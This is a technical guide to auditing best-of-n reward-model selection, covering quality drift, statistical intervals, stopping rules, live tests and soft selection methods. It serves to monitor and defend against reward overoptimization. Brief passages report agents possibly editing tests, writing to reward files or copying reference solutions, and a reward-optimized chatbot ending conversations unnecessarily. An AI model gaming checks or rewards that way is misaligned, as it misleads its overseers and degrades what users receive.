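| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every set of n candidates from the pool is a fair draw from the base model, so the estimate is right on average for each n, but it is not equally precise. The top candidate has a weight of n/K, which is 25% for n = 16 in a pool of 64 and 100% when n equals K. When n equals K, the estimate for a prompt is a single label, so K should be well above the n that matters most.

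If the system breaks ties in score at random, the operator should replace each tied candidate's label with the average label of its tied group. A sorting routine that keeps tied candidates in their original order would arbitrarily rank some above others. Ties are common. Across the 65 combinations of task and reward model that Gui and colleagues examined, the median combination had at least one tie in 73% of prompts, though a tie affected which candidates made the top four in only 7%.

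The operator computes this curve for each prompt and then averages the curves. Sorting the candidates for all prompts in a single list would be a mistake, because scores for different prompts have no common zero point. If the labels come from pairwise choices, a candidate's label can be its win rate against other answers to the same prompt, and the formula stays the same.

### Step 4: plot quality against rank and compute the tail excess

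Averaging the labels at each rank over all prompts gives an estimate of Q, the curve of true quality against score rank. This estimate helps to explain a dip in the curve from step 3. The limit on turning points that Gui and colleagues proved for V(n) also holds for any finite pool, so if quality falls as n grows, the estimate of Q must also fall at some ranks. The operator can then read the answers at those ranks.

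The tail excess summarizes the top of the plot in one number. In its general form, for the m highest-scoring of K candidates, it is:

tail excess = average of the top m labels − average of all K labels

The tail excess depends on the choice of m. In the pool of four above, it is −0.5 for the top candidate alone and 0 for the top two, although quality has already fallen at n = 3. A useful guide is to make m about K/n, since the winner of n candidates usually comes from about the top 1/n of the ranking. Gui and colleagues used the top 4 of 32, which suits an n of about 8. Using the top 2 instead made the tail excess negative for one more combination, on graduate-level science questions. Using the top 8 changed it from slightly negative to slightly positive for Eurus-RM-7B on Python programs, even though that combination was the clearest example of quality rising and then falling.

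A negative tail excess doesn't show whether a smaller n would help, which depends on the shape of the curve from step 3. If quality rises with rank and then falls, a small n can still be useful. If quality falls from the lowest rank onwards, the best choice is not to use the reward model on that task.

Adding candidates can lower accuracy even when the tail excess is positive. If answers are correct 60% of the time on average, 80% in the top tenth and 70% in the top hundredth, the tail excess for the top hundredth is +10 points. But once n is large enough that most selected answers come from the top hundredth, accuracy is already past its peak.

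### Step 5: put an interval on the fall from the peak

Suppose the estimated curve peaks at n = 8 and is two points lower at n = K. Some of that drop may not be real, because the operator picked the highest point of a noisy curve. If true quality were the same at eight values of n, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate would be 1.4 points above the last one on average. Real estimates at neighbouring values of n share most of their errors, so the bias is smaller but not zero.

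An ordinary 95% interval for the fall ignores this choice. A simultaneous interval allows for it by covering the fall from every n under consideration at once:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement, as many as in the original sample, keeping all the candidates for each prompt together.
2. Recompute the fall from each n to K.
3. For each n, divide the difference between the new fall and the original one by the standard error of the fall, and keep the largest absolute value over all n.
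4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and find the value c that 95% of these largest differences stay below.
5. The interval for each fall is the original estimate plus or minus c standard errors.

Resampling individual candidates instead of prompts would make the interval too narrow because, as Shah and Li point out, candidates from the same pool are not independent repetitions of the experiment. A thousand candidates for ten prompts still provide only ten prompts' worth of evidence about how the system handles new prompts.

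Gui and colleagues count a downturn only when the whole interval is above zero. For Tulu-3 8B without questions, they measured a fall of 6.0 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8, so it counts as a downturn. Skywork Qwen3-4B, another reward model, had a positive tail excess with the right questions. When they attached the wrong question to each answer, correctness peaked at n = 8 and then fell by 2.3 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.8. That result doesn't establish a downturn, but the loss could still be almost five points. An operator should check the upper end of the interval before deciding that a large n is harmless.

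### Step 6: choose a cap on half the prompts and test it on the other half

If the operator chooses a cap on n and measures its benefit on the same prompts, the benefit will look too large, for the same reason that the fall from the peak does. The operator can avoid this by choosing the cap on one set of prompts and measuring its benefit on another.

Gui and colleagues divided the prompts for each combination into two halves with the same mix of base models. They computed the tail excess on the first half. If the excess was negative, they chose the cap from eight values between 1 and 32 that gave the highest quality on that half. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then measured the quality on the second half, compared it with the quality at n = 32, and repeated the process with the halves swapped.

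The 65 combinations gave 130 such tests. In nine of them, the best cap from one half clearly improved quality on the other. Eight of the nine were on Python programs. Gui and colleagues then used the AUC to measure how well the tail excess on the first half predicted where a cap would help. The AUC here is the chance that the tail excess was lower in a randomly chosen test where the cap helped than in one where it did not. A useless predictor would have an AUC of 0.5.

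| Predictor of where a cap helps | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Wide spread among the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The interval for the difference between the first two predictors, −0.003 to 0.042, includes zero, so the data don't show that the tail excess is a better predictor than rank accuracy. The third predictor uses scores without labels and, as the theory suggests, it didn't work.

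The caps raised correctness by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 combinations, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.68. The average gain was 9.2 points on the six combinations with a negative tail excess, which account for nearly all of the overall gain (9.2 × 6/65 ≈ 0.85). After correction for the number of tests, four of the six had gains that were unlikely to be due to chance.

The best n was 1 for four of the six reward models, and these four produced about four-fifths of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from not using reward models that an ordinary accuracy test would also have rejected. The validation shows that the procedure finds such models and that its decisions hold up on new prompts. The tail excess should have an advantage over an accuracy test when a reward model ranks well in general but fails at the very top. The evidence that it can find such a model is much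 weaker, because the data contained no clear example of one. The six failures also came from scoring the same answers to the same 507 programming problems, so they are not six independent confirmations.

### How many prompts and labels

Detecting a rare defect requires a large pool. Suppose the base model's answers are correct 80% of the time, except that the 1% with the highest scores are correct only 60% of the time. The table shows how far correctness falls from n = 1 to n = K, and roughly how many prompts an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. The table assumes the base model's average correctness is known.

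| Candidates per prompt (K) | Fall in correctness | Prompts needed | Candidates to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 32 | 5.3 points | 530 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 110 | 11,000 |
| 300 | 18.8 points | 50 | 16,000 |

With ten candidates per prompt, the winner rarely comes from the defective top 1%, so detecting the effect takes thousands of prompts. The most efficient design uses about 100 candidates per prompt, which puts one in the top 1% on average. A defect in the top 0.1% would require about 1,000 candidates per prompt. The prompt counts are minimums, since 50 or 110 prompts are too few to represent varied use, and detecting a defect that affects only one kind of prompt requires enough prompts of that kind.

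Detecting a small decline takes many more prompts, even when K is large. Gui and colleagues measured a fall of 0.7 points on primary-school mathematics with the Skywork 1B reward model, using 1,319 prompts with 256 answers each. The interval extended about one point to either side. If the estimate stayed the same, it would take about 2,500 prompts for the interval to exclude zero. An operator therefore has to decide how small a loss is worth detecting before choosing the number of prompts.

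Labelling 50,000 candidates by hand may be too expensive even when generating and scoring them is not. Most of the labels would add little, because the estimator gives low-ranked candidates almost no weight at large n. In a pool of 100, the ten highest-scoring candidates have 58% of the weight at n = 8 and 98% at n = 32. A sensible plan is to label the top ten candidates for every prompt, plus five chosen at random from the other 90. Each of those five represents 18 candidates, so the operator multiplies its weight by 18. With 500 prompts, this takes 7,500 labels instead of 50,000 and still gives an unbiased estimate at every n. If labellers often disagree, second opinions are also most useful for the top few candidates.

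### When each prompt has only one label

Logs from ordinary use often contain one answer per prompt, with one piece of feedback on it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the quality of best-of-n from such data. For each logged prompt, the operator draws more candidates from the base model and scores them, but doesn't label them. The operator uses the scores to estimate u, the share of the base model's answers that score lower than the logged one. The operator then weights the logged label by n u^(n−1), which is how often best-of-n returns answers at that rank relative to the base model.

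With n = 16, a label on an answer at the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.0005, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 13.8, so a few prompts determine the result. If each of P prompts has a label on one randomly chosen answer, the weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average of 2P/n labels. Schweisthal and colleagues had 3,973 prompts from a set of primary-school mathematics problems, and at n = 256 their effective sample size was about 25.

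They reduce the noise by adding a model that predicts true quality from the score. For each prompt, the estimate is

average predicted quality of the winners + n u^(n−1) × (label − predicted quality of the logged answer)

The second term corrects the predictions where the labels show that they are wrong. At n = 256, this made the intervals much narrower than weighting alone, but they were still 13 to 36 points wide. They were also too narrow for their stated confidence level, since the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75 to 90% of the time. Without the correction, the predictions were off by 1 to 10 points, and from n = 4 onwards their intervals never contained the true value. Predicted quality therefore cannot replace labels, even when the predictor was built from 3,500 fully labelled prompts of the same kind.

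Schweisthal and colleagues also give a cautious rule for choosing n. For each n under consideration, it computes a lower bound on the improvement over n = 1, with all the bounds valid at once. It picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the rule should choose a harmful n at most 5% of the time. In their tests with an older reward model, it did so in 12% of repetitions with one base model and 14% with another. When they allowed n up to 512 instead of 256, these figures rose to 24% and 33%. The rule can thus fail despite its guarantee when the permitted values of n are too large for the amount of labelled data. The simplest protection is to leave out any n for which 2P/n is below a few hundred.

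### Mistakes that make an audit misleading

The operator needs a new labelled pool after a change of base model, system instructions or temperature. Labelled answers from another base model are not a reliable substitute, because the tail excess changed sign between base models in all six programming failures. Averaging over several base models doesn't solve this, because a minority of answers with inflated scores can dominate the top of the ranking. Shah and Li note that a pool with four answers from each of two models also behaves differently from a pool of eight answers from one model.

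Extrapolating the curve beyond n = K is also unreliable, because a rare defect may not appear in a pool of only K candidates. Measuring drift for a system that will compare 200 candidates requires a pool of at least 200.

Another mistake is to judge the winners with a model closely related to the reward model that selected them, since errors the two models share can hide a decline in quality. Training the judging model on separate comparisons, as Nakano and colleagues did, removes shared errors that come from chance features of one data set, but not those that come from habits the labellers have in common.

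## Signs of drift when labels are scarce, and checks in live use

A labelled audit takes thousands of judgements and describes the system only as it was on the day of the audit. The selection step already computes scores for every request, so an operator would like to use them to spot the first signs of drift and save the labels for cases that look suspicious.

### A stopping rule that needs no labels

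Yano and colleagues built such a rule on n*, their estimate of the number of candidates at which the best-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one. Computing n* requires the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each group. Without labels the operator doesn't know the groups, so the rule guesses them from the scores for a single prompt:

1. Draw and score 32 candidates. Below that number the approximation behind n* is too rough.
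2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far.
3. Treat the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
4. If the lower distribution has the larger standard deviation, compute n* from the two means and standard deviations.
5. If n* is no larger than the number of candidates drawn, stop and return the one with the highest score. Otherwise draw another and go back to step 2, up to the planned n.

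Suppose the planned n is 256, and the fit gives a higher distribution with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 1.0 and a lower one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. Then n* is 90, so the rule continues past 32 candidates and, if the fit stays the same, stops at about 90.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a base model. Each pair had 10,000 stored answers, and they simulated selection 1,000 times at each n. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs for four reward models with a planned n of 8,192. The last three columns cover only the problems where selection had a downturn.

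| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with the rule | Candidates saved | Downturn problems, no stopping | With the rule | Best fixed n from 32 up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 28% | 3.7 | 7.9 | 16.3 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 21% | 17.9 | 20.0 | 26.1 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 28% | 4.9 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 11.6 | 19.0 |

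On the downturn problems, the rule recovered between a quarter and a little under half of what selection had lost since its peak. Across all problems, accuracy hardly changed, and the main benefit was needing 21 to 32% fewer candidates.

An operator could also generate fewer candidates by choosing a smaller n for every prompt. The two approaches can be compared at the same average number of candidates by interpolating between the published figures. For a planned n of up to about 2,000, they come within 0.2 points of each other, with neither consistently ahead. At 8,192, the rule leads by 0.1 to 0.8 points. The rule did better against five versions of a stopping rule by Kalayci and colleagues. With an average of 1,024 candidates per prompt, it reached 33.9%, while the versions with a result at that average reached 31.5 to 32.2%. At 32 candidates, Kalayci's versions were level or slightly ahead.

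### When the fit misleads

The rule depends on the assumption in step 3, and the labels show how often it fails. In most of the 11% of problem instances where incorrect answers had the higher average score, they also had the larger spread, so selection only does harm. The scores then form a wide distribution above a narrow one, which doesn't trigger the rule, so sampling runs to the planned n. In the remaining 1.4% of instances, the correct answers had the lower mean and the larger spread, and the rule may stop sampling just before selection would have started to recover.

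Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the means are at least one point apart, as a safeguard. That cuts the 1.4% to 0.4%, but it also cuts the share of instances in which the rule could help from 71% to 57%. The size of a point also differs between reward models. When Llama 3 8B answers competition mathematics problems, its correct and incorrect answers are about 7 points apart on average under Skywork's Llama-based model and 0.9 points apart under RM-RB2, the model in the table that gained most from the rule.

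These percentages describe the groups as labeled. They don't show that the two fitted distributions match those groups, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. In one set of competition problems, the incorrect answers' scores under Skywork Qwen3-8B passed a standard test for a normal distribution on only 9% of problems. Correct answers' scores are often skewed, with most near the top and a long tail of low ones. Fitting two normal distributions to a single group of that shape tends to produce a narrow one at high scores and a wide one at lower scores, which is the pattern that makes the rule stop. This is harmless when every answer to a prompt is correct, but when some are incorrect, the fit can split the correct answers in two and give an n* that has little to do with errors.

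Sampling error also makes estimates of n* unreliable. In the example above, suppose the 90 candidates are split equally between the groups and the operator somehow knows which group each belongs to. The difference in standard deviations is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.19. A difference one standard error higher gives an n* of 11, while one standard error lower gives more than 100,000. The rule will tend to stop sampling too soon because it checks again after every new candidate, and a single low estimate of n* is enough to end sampling.

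### Why the shape of the scores is not enough

Gui and colleagues tested one score-only signal, the spread among the highest scores, as a predictor of where a cap on n would help. Its AUC was only 0.355, but the wide interval includes 0.5, the value expected by chance, so the result is better evidence that the signal is useless than that it predicts in the wrong direction.

Their explanation takes one line of Bayes' rule. Let p₁(s) be how common the score s is among correct answers and p₀(s) how common it is among incorrect ones:

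odds that an answer scoring s is correct = base odds × p₁(s) / p₀(s)

When n is large, the result of selection depends on this ratio at the highest scores. An operator without labels sees only the scores of correct and incorrect answers mixed together, and the same mixture is compatible with opposite ratios. In the earlier example, half the answers are correct, the incorrect half have a lower mean score but a larger spread, and accuracy peaks at 65% with about five candidates. If the labels are swapped and the scores stay the same, accuracy with five candidates becomes 35%, and it climbs towards 100% as n grows into the many thousands. No statistic of the scores can distinguish the two cases, because the scores are identical.

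The rule by Yano and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming which group is correct, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. Their data came mostly from settings where the assumption holds. The failures that Gui and colleagues found came from Python programs, where four of the six failing reward models ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not. The rule could not have helped there anyway, because it never stops before 32 candidates and those pools contained exactly 32.

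A fair test would run both signals on the same labelled pools, with several hundred candidates per prompt, and include tasks on which rank accuracy is near or below 50%. It should report whether accuracy falls beyond the point where the rule stops, and compare the rule with a fixed n that uses the same average compute. Until someone runs that test, the rule is best limited to tasks where a small labelled sample has confirmed its assumption. About 200 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, each pair from a different prompt, are enough to tell a rank accuracy of 60% from 50%. This checks the assumption only on average, so individual prompts can still violate it.

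### Other cheap signals

A second reward model can score the winners that the first one picked. In the Gaussian example with sixteen candidates, the winner's average score is 2.50, half from quality and half from error. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, it gives the winner 1.25 on average, and the average gap between their scores equals the full overrating. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second model gives the winner 2.25 on average, and the gap is only a fifth of the overrating. Strong disagreement is therefore a reason to inspect the winners, but agreement is weak reassurance, particularly when the models were trained on similar data. The two sets of scores also need to be on a common scale for the gap to be meaningful.

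Most people look for growing length as a sign of drift, but it isn't always reliable. Gui and colleagues used Tulu-3 8B to score competition mathematics answers in four input formats, one of which produced a clear downturn, and compared the top 1% of answers with the rest.

| What the reward model read | Length of the top 1% | Boxed final answer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | −2.0% | +8.4 points | +5.3 points |
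| Answer with the question masked | +0.6% | +6.7 points | +4.8 points |
| Answer with the wrong question | +2.7% | +2.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Answer alone (the downturn) | −2.9% | −2.6 points | −3.1 points |

The answers that caused the downturn were slightly shorter than average, so an alarm for growing length would have missed them. The share of answers with a boxed final answer rose and fell with correctness across all four formats. This is partly because the marking method looked for the box, and four conditions with one reward model are weak evidence. Still, the result suggests monitoring both length and features that a good answer to the particular task must have, such as a final result or a working function.

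One useful check is to compare the chosen outputs with random candidates for the same prompts. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) does this for software agents, using a model to select each action. The model chose actions that install a package more often than uniform selection did, which raised the suspicion that agents were fetching answers from outside. A judge then reviewed all 2,300 successful attempts for edits to the tests, writes to the reward file or copying from the reference solution. It flagged 17, and the rate of flagged attempts in settings with selection never differed significantly from the baseline. But no setting had more than three flagged attempts, so the comparison could have missed even a doubling of the rate.

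Similarity among the winners is harder to interpret. Outputs grow more alike when a reward model favours a stock phrase, but also when selection succeeds, because correct solutions to one problem tend to resemble each other. The gap between the winner's score and the median is also ambiguous. For normally distributed scores, it widens from 1.8 standard deviations with 16 candidates to 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000, whether the scores reflect quality or noise. The gap is also closely related to the spread that failed in the test by Gui and colleagues. If the number of candidates is fixed, a sudden change in the gap does show that something upstream has changed, which is a good reason to run a new audit.

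### Comparison arms in live use

An operator can test whether selection still helps by removing or reducing it for a few users chosen at random. One small group receives a single draw, another receives the highest-scoring of a smaller set of candidates, and the operator compares their judgements with everyone else's. A system that already draws 64 candidates doesn't need to generate more for this test, because it can use the first candidate as the single draw and the highest-scoring of the first four as the best-of-4. All groups should wait equally long for their answers, or the comparison will partly measure speed.

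*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018) describes live tests of an early system for choosing a chatbot's replies. Each Alexa user who started a conversation got one of several selection policies at random. The researchers ran all the policies at the same time because the mix of users changed with the hour, the weekday and the holiday season. They also excluded scores from returning users, whose earlier conversations could affect their ratings. The longer account, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), reports about 200 users for each of six policies. One policy's average score was 2.74 ± 0.21, which is too imprecise to detect a small decline.

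Published tests from larger deployments cover related questions. The closest to a single-draw arm is in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), in which the chatbot company Chai compared three small reward models with no reward model over thirty days and found that using one slowed the loss of users. Retention is an imperfect measure of true quality, since people may return to a chatbot that flatters them. The video platform Kuaishou uses selection on a far larger scale, where a generator proposes about 70 lists of videos and an evaluator picks one. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 5% of traffic in which a new evaluator raised time spent in the app by 0.35%. The evaluators for both groups chose from about 70 lists, so the test can't show whether choosing from 20 would have served users better.

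*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) concerns training rather than selection, but its results also bear on what to measure in live use. The developers trained a model using a prediction of whether users would leave a "love" reaction, then tested three versions on at least a million prompts each. The most heavily optimized version received 28% more of these reactions than the baseline, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. A live test that counted only the reactions would have ranked it first. Live comparisons should therefore measure an outcome other than the signal that trained the reward model, and someone should read a sample of the outputs.

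None of these live tests varied the number of candidates, so none could have found a peak n. The gains Anthropic reported for its selection procedure came from benchmarks, not users. The logic of randomized experiments supports using comparison arms, but there is not yet a public record of downturns detected this way.

### How many judgements it takes

Suppose users see two answers side by side in random order, one selected from 64 candidates and one a single draw. If selection made no difference, the selected answer would win 50% of the time. The operator wants an 80% chance of noticing a true win rate of 48%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent judgements required is

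(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.48 × 0.52))² / (0.50 − 0.48)² ≈ 4,900

Because of the square in the denominator, small effects take many more judgements to detect. A win rate of 45% takes about 780 judgements, and 49% takes 19,600. Ties reduce the number needed, because a tie counted as half a win adds no noise. If 30% of judgements are ties and the win rate is still 48%, about 3,400 are enough. Repeated judgements by the same people increase the number needed. At a 48% win rate without ties, five judgements per user with a correlation of 0.1 between them raise it to about 6,900, from nearly 1,400 users.

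When answers are either right or wrong, a win rate of 48% corresponds to a loss of four percentage points in correctness, which is large enough to matter. Many products can't show users two answers, so they must compare approval rates between separate groups. Detecting a fall from 60% approval to 56% takes about 2,400 ratings in each of two equal groups. If only 5% of users get the single draw, it takes about 1,260 ratings from them and 23,900 from the rest. With one rating per 50 requests, this uneven split requires roughly 1.3 million requests.

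The operator should also fix the date of the analysis in advance. Testing at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first result significant at the 5% level raises the false-alarm rate to about 19%.

### Human review of the highest scorers

Comparison arms detect changes in the average but rarely detect rare, serious failures. If reviewers find no dangerous answer among 300 random winners, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Reviewers can find more failures per output read by concentrating on the outputs most likely to be overrated, such as winners whose scores are furthest above the median for their prompt. Suppose 200 of 100,000 winners are seriously wrong and half of those are in the top 1% by this gap. Reviewers would find about one for every 500 outputs read at random, but one for every ten read from the top 1%.

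The concentration in that example is an assumption, and the operator has to check it by also reviewing some ordinary winners. The operator should mix in a few single draws, so that reviewers can tell whether a fault comes from selection or from the base model. Reviewers should not see the scores or know which group an output came from.

### When to repeat the audit

Any change in how the system presents text to the reward model calls for a new audit, as do changes to the base model, its instructions or its temperature. In the four-format experiment, changing how the text was presented moved the peak from 64 candidates to 4.

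An operator can catch that last kind of fault within minutes by rescoring a frozen set of labelled prompts and candidates after every software change and comparing the rankings with the saved ones. In the Tulu experiment, rank accuracy on the stored answers fell from 74% to 58%, and this check would have flagged the drop before any user saw a result. The frozen set can't replace a new audit after the base model changes, because its candidates come from the old model.

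Changes in what users request are easier to overlook, since nobody has to approve them. Suppose selection raises correctness by five points on mathematics and lowers it by seventeen on programs. If programs make up 10% of requests and mathematics the rest, selection raises average correctness by 2.8 points. If the share of programs grows to 30%, selection lowers the average by 1.6 points, even though no component of the system has changed. An operator should therefore record the mix of tasks each week, report the comparison arms separately for each common task, and draw new prompts for an audit when the mix has changed.

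## Setting the number of candidates and softening the choice

If an audit shows that true quality falls when the system draws many candidates, the operator can keep the reward model and rely on it less. The simplest way is to draw fewer candidates. Another is to draw a large pool but sometimes return an answer other than the top-scoring one. Both methods only change how often the system returns answers from each part of the reward model's ranking, and they add no information about which answers are good.

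### Capping n

Capping the number of candidates requires no new software and reduces the compute each request needs. It usually sacrifices little quality, because each extra candidate adds less than the one before. Gui and colleagues prove that the gain from one more candidate equals an average slope of the quality curve Q near the top of the ranking, divided by (n + 1)(n + 2). If a reward model ranks perfectly and quality rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the ranking, the 33rd candidate adds 0.0009, and all the candidates after the 32nd add at most about 0.03 in total.

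Adding candidates keeps improving the output for longer when quality has no upper limit. In the Gaussian example with equal spreads of quality and error, capping the pool at 32 candidates keeps 88% of the gain from 64 candidates, but only 64% of the gain from 1,000. A cap also does more harm on prompts that the base model rarely gets right. If 1% of its answers are correct, a pool of 32 has a 28% chance of containing a correct one, and a pool of 256 has a 92% chance.

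Setting the cap too low is usually a smaller mistake than setting it too high. In the earlier example where the top 1% of the ranking is worthless, four candidates give 0.76, close to the peak of 0.81, while 100 give 0.36. If the labelled pool doesn't show clearly where the peak is, the operator should pick a value towards the lower end of the plausible range.

A single cap for all prompts is crude because the ranking fails at different points on different prompts. Suppose the reward model ranks perfectly on half the prompts, but on the other half the top 10% of its ranking is worthless. The best single cap is five candidates, which gives an average quality of 0.64. A cap of three on the faulty half and 64 on the sound half would raise the average to 0.74. An operator can get some of that improvement by setting a separate cap for each kind of task, provided the labelled pool has enough prompts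 of each kind.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n keeps all n candidates and chooses among them at random, with higher scores more likely. If candidate i has score s(i), then

P(return candidate i) = exp(λ s(i)) / Σ exp(λ s(j)), with the sum over all n candidates

The inverse temperature λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, so the choice is equivalent to a single draw from the base model. As λ grows without limit, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

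Suppose a reward model gives three candidates scores of 1, 2 and 3, and their true qualities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. The model correctly ranks the worst candidate last but ranks the second-best first. The table compares several ways of choosing among them.

| Rule | Chance of returning the answer with score 1, 2, 3 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three at random | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.47 |
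| Top score | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.50 |
| Soft choice, λ = 1 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.54 |
| Top score of two candidates drawn from the three | 0%, 33%, 67% | 0.60 |
| Either of the top two at random | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.65 |

The soft choice beats both extremes, but tuning λ further barely helps, since the best value, about 1.2, also gives 0.54. Capping the draw at two candidates instead of three does better here because it never returns the worst answer, which the soft choice returns 9% of the time. The ranking of the methods depends on the position of the good answer. With the first two qualities swapped, picking the top score does best at 0.50, followed by the soft choice at 0.43 and the cap at 0.37.

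The effect of λ depends on the units of the score. If the three scores were instead 10, 20 and 30, λ = 1 would return the top answer more than 99.99% of the time. Reward models differ in their units, and one model may spread its scores widely on some prompts and narrowly on others. Khalaf and colleagues therefore convert scores to ranks between 0 and 1 before applying λ. This gives λ the same effect on every prompt but discards the size of the gaps between scores, so the system can no longer distinguish a clear winner from a near tie.

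*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure equivalent to soft selection, which adds independent Gumbel noise to every score and returns the candidate with the highest total. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3/λ. Using soft selection therefore means deliberately making the reward model less accurate. This can help when the highest scores are misleading, but otherwise it discards useful information.

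### What the mathematics guarantees

Soft best-of-n approximates an ideal distribution, the one that maximises

average score − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the base model

The ideal distribution multiplies the probability of every possible output by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. No system can compute this directly, because rescaling requires summing over every text the base model could write. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that soft selection from n candidates approaches the ideal at a rate proportional to 1/n. When the scores are ranks and λ is well above 1, the KL divergence between soft selection and the ideal is at most about log(1 + (λ/2 − 1)/n). With λ = 10 and 100 candidates, this bound is about 0.04 nats.

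Aminian and colleagues bound how far soft selection can move from the base model. For scores between 0 and 1,

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−λ)) )

The bound is zero at λ = 0 and rises to log n as λ grows. In between, it can be very loose, which makes it a poor guide to setting λ. With 64 candidates and λ = 5, the bound is 3.8 nats, but the ideal distribution for that λ is only 0.65 nats from the base model. Even ordinary best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats from the base model.

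They also bound the regret, which is the gap in true quality between the best possible answer and the one the system returns:

regret ≤ √ε × (√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2 log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n)) + log(C₂)/λ

Here C₁ is 1 divided by the chance that the base model produces a top-scoring answer, and C₂ is the same for a truly best answer. The quantity ε averages the reward model's squared errors, giving large errors more weight as λ rises. At λ = 0 it is the ordinary mean squared error, and for plain best-of-n it is the largest squared error on any possible output, however rare. Softening the choice reduces ε but adds log(C₂)/λ, which accounts for sometimes passing over a better answer. When the reward model makes no errors, only this added term remains, and plain best-of-n has the better bound.

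These bounds explain the trade-off but don't show how large it is. In a numerical example, Aminian and colleagues let every answer have a quality of 0 or 1, the base model produce a best answer 5% of the time, and the reward model err on 5% of answers. With 256 candidates, the upper bound on regret for soft selection is smallest at λ = 1.9, where it is about 5.2, compared with 9.3 for plain best-of-n. Regret can't exceed 1 on this quality scale, so neither bound rules out any possible regret. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that soft selection has the smaller regret.

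Aminian and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence. A small language model, OLMo-2 1B, wrote up to 256 answers to prompts that test whether a model can be provoked into harmful replies, and GPT-4o rated how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, harmlessness fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the fall. But all the scores with that model stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 on a 0-to-1 scale, while with a stronger reward model they ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, so replacing the weak model would have helped far more than softening its choices. The researchers also chose λ by trying a range of values, and anyone using the method needs labels to do the same.

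### A random number of candidates

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. For each prompt, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. With μ = 15, it generates 16 candidates on average, and the number usually falls between 12 and 20.

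The method comes close to the ideal distribution because of how the winner's rank varies. For rank u, Best-of-Poisson has the density

(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1))

The ideal density is proportional to exp(λu), so the Best-of-Poisson density differs from it mainly by the factor μu + 1, which changes slowly near the top of the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues matched the two distributions to give the same average rank, then compared their KL divergences numerically. The divergence for Best-of-Poisson never exceeded the ideal's by more than 0.007 nats.

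Plain best-of-n is almost as close to the ideal as Best-of-Poisson. The excess of best-of-n over the ideal is about 0.002 nats with 16 candidates, and it is largest with three, at about 0.023. The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ need not be a whole number. Going from one candidate to two in best-of-n raises the winner's average rank from 0.50 to 0.67, while Best-of-Poisson with μ = 0.5 gives 0.57. This finer control helps only when the best strength of selection is very weak.

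The trade-off is also between the score and KL divergence, and does not include true quality. If the highest-scoring answers are bad, a method that reaches high scores efficiently still selects them.

### Finding the setting with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues use to choose n, λ or μ. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of candidates with their scores and labels of true quality, as in the audit. The operator does this once.
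2. Replace each score with its rank u among the answers to the same prompt.
3. Take a trial value of n. A small rise in n changes the density of the winner's rank, n u^(n−1), by a proportion 1/n + log u. With n = 16, the change is positive above rank 0.94 and negative below it.
4. Multiply each label by the density and by this proportion, and average the results over the ranks. This estimates the marginal gain, which is how fast true quality changes as n rises.
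5. Search for the n at which the marginal gain is zero, and round it to a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented curve on which true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is a candidate's rank. Quality peaks at rank 0.92, then falls to zero. If the peak quality is scaled to 1, a single draw averages 0.19. The marginal gain from adding candidates reaches zero at n = 12.5, and both 12 and 13 candidates give an average quality of 0.68. With 80 candidates, the average falls to 0.32.

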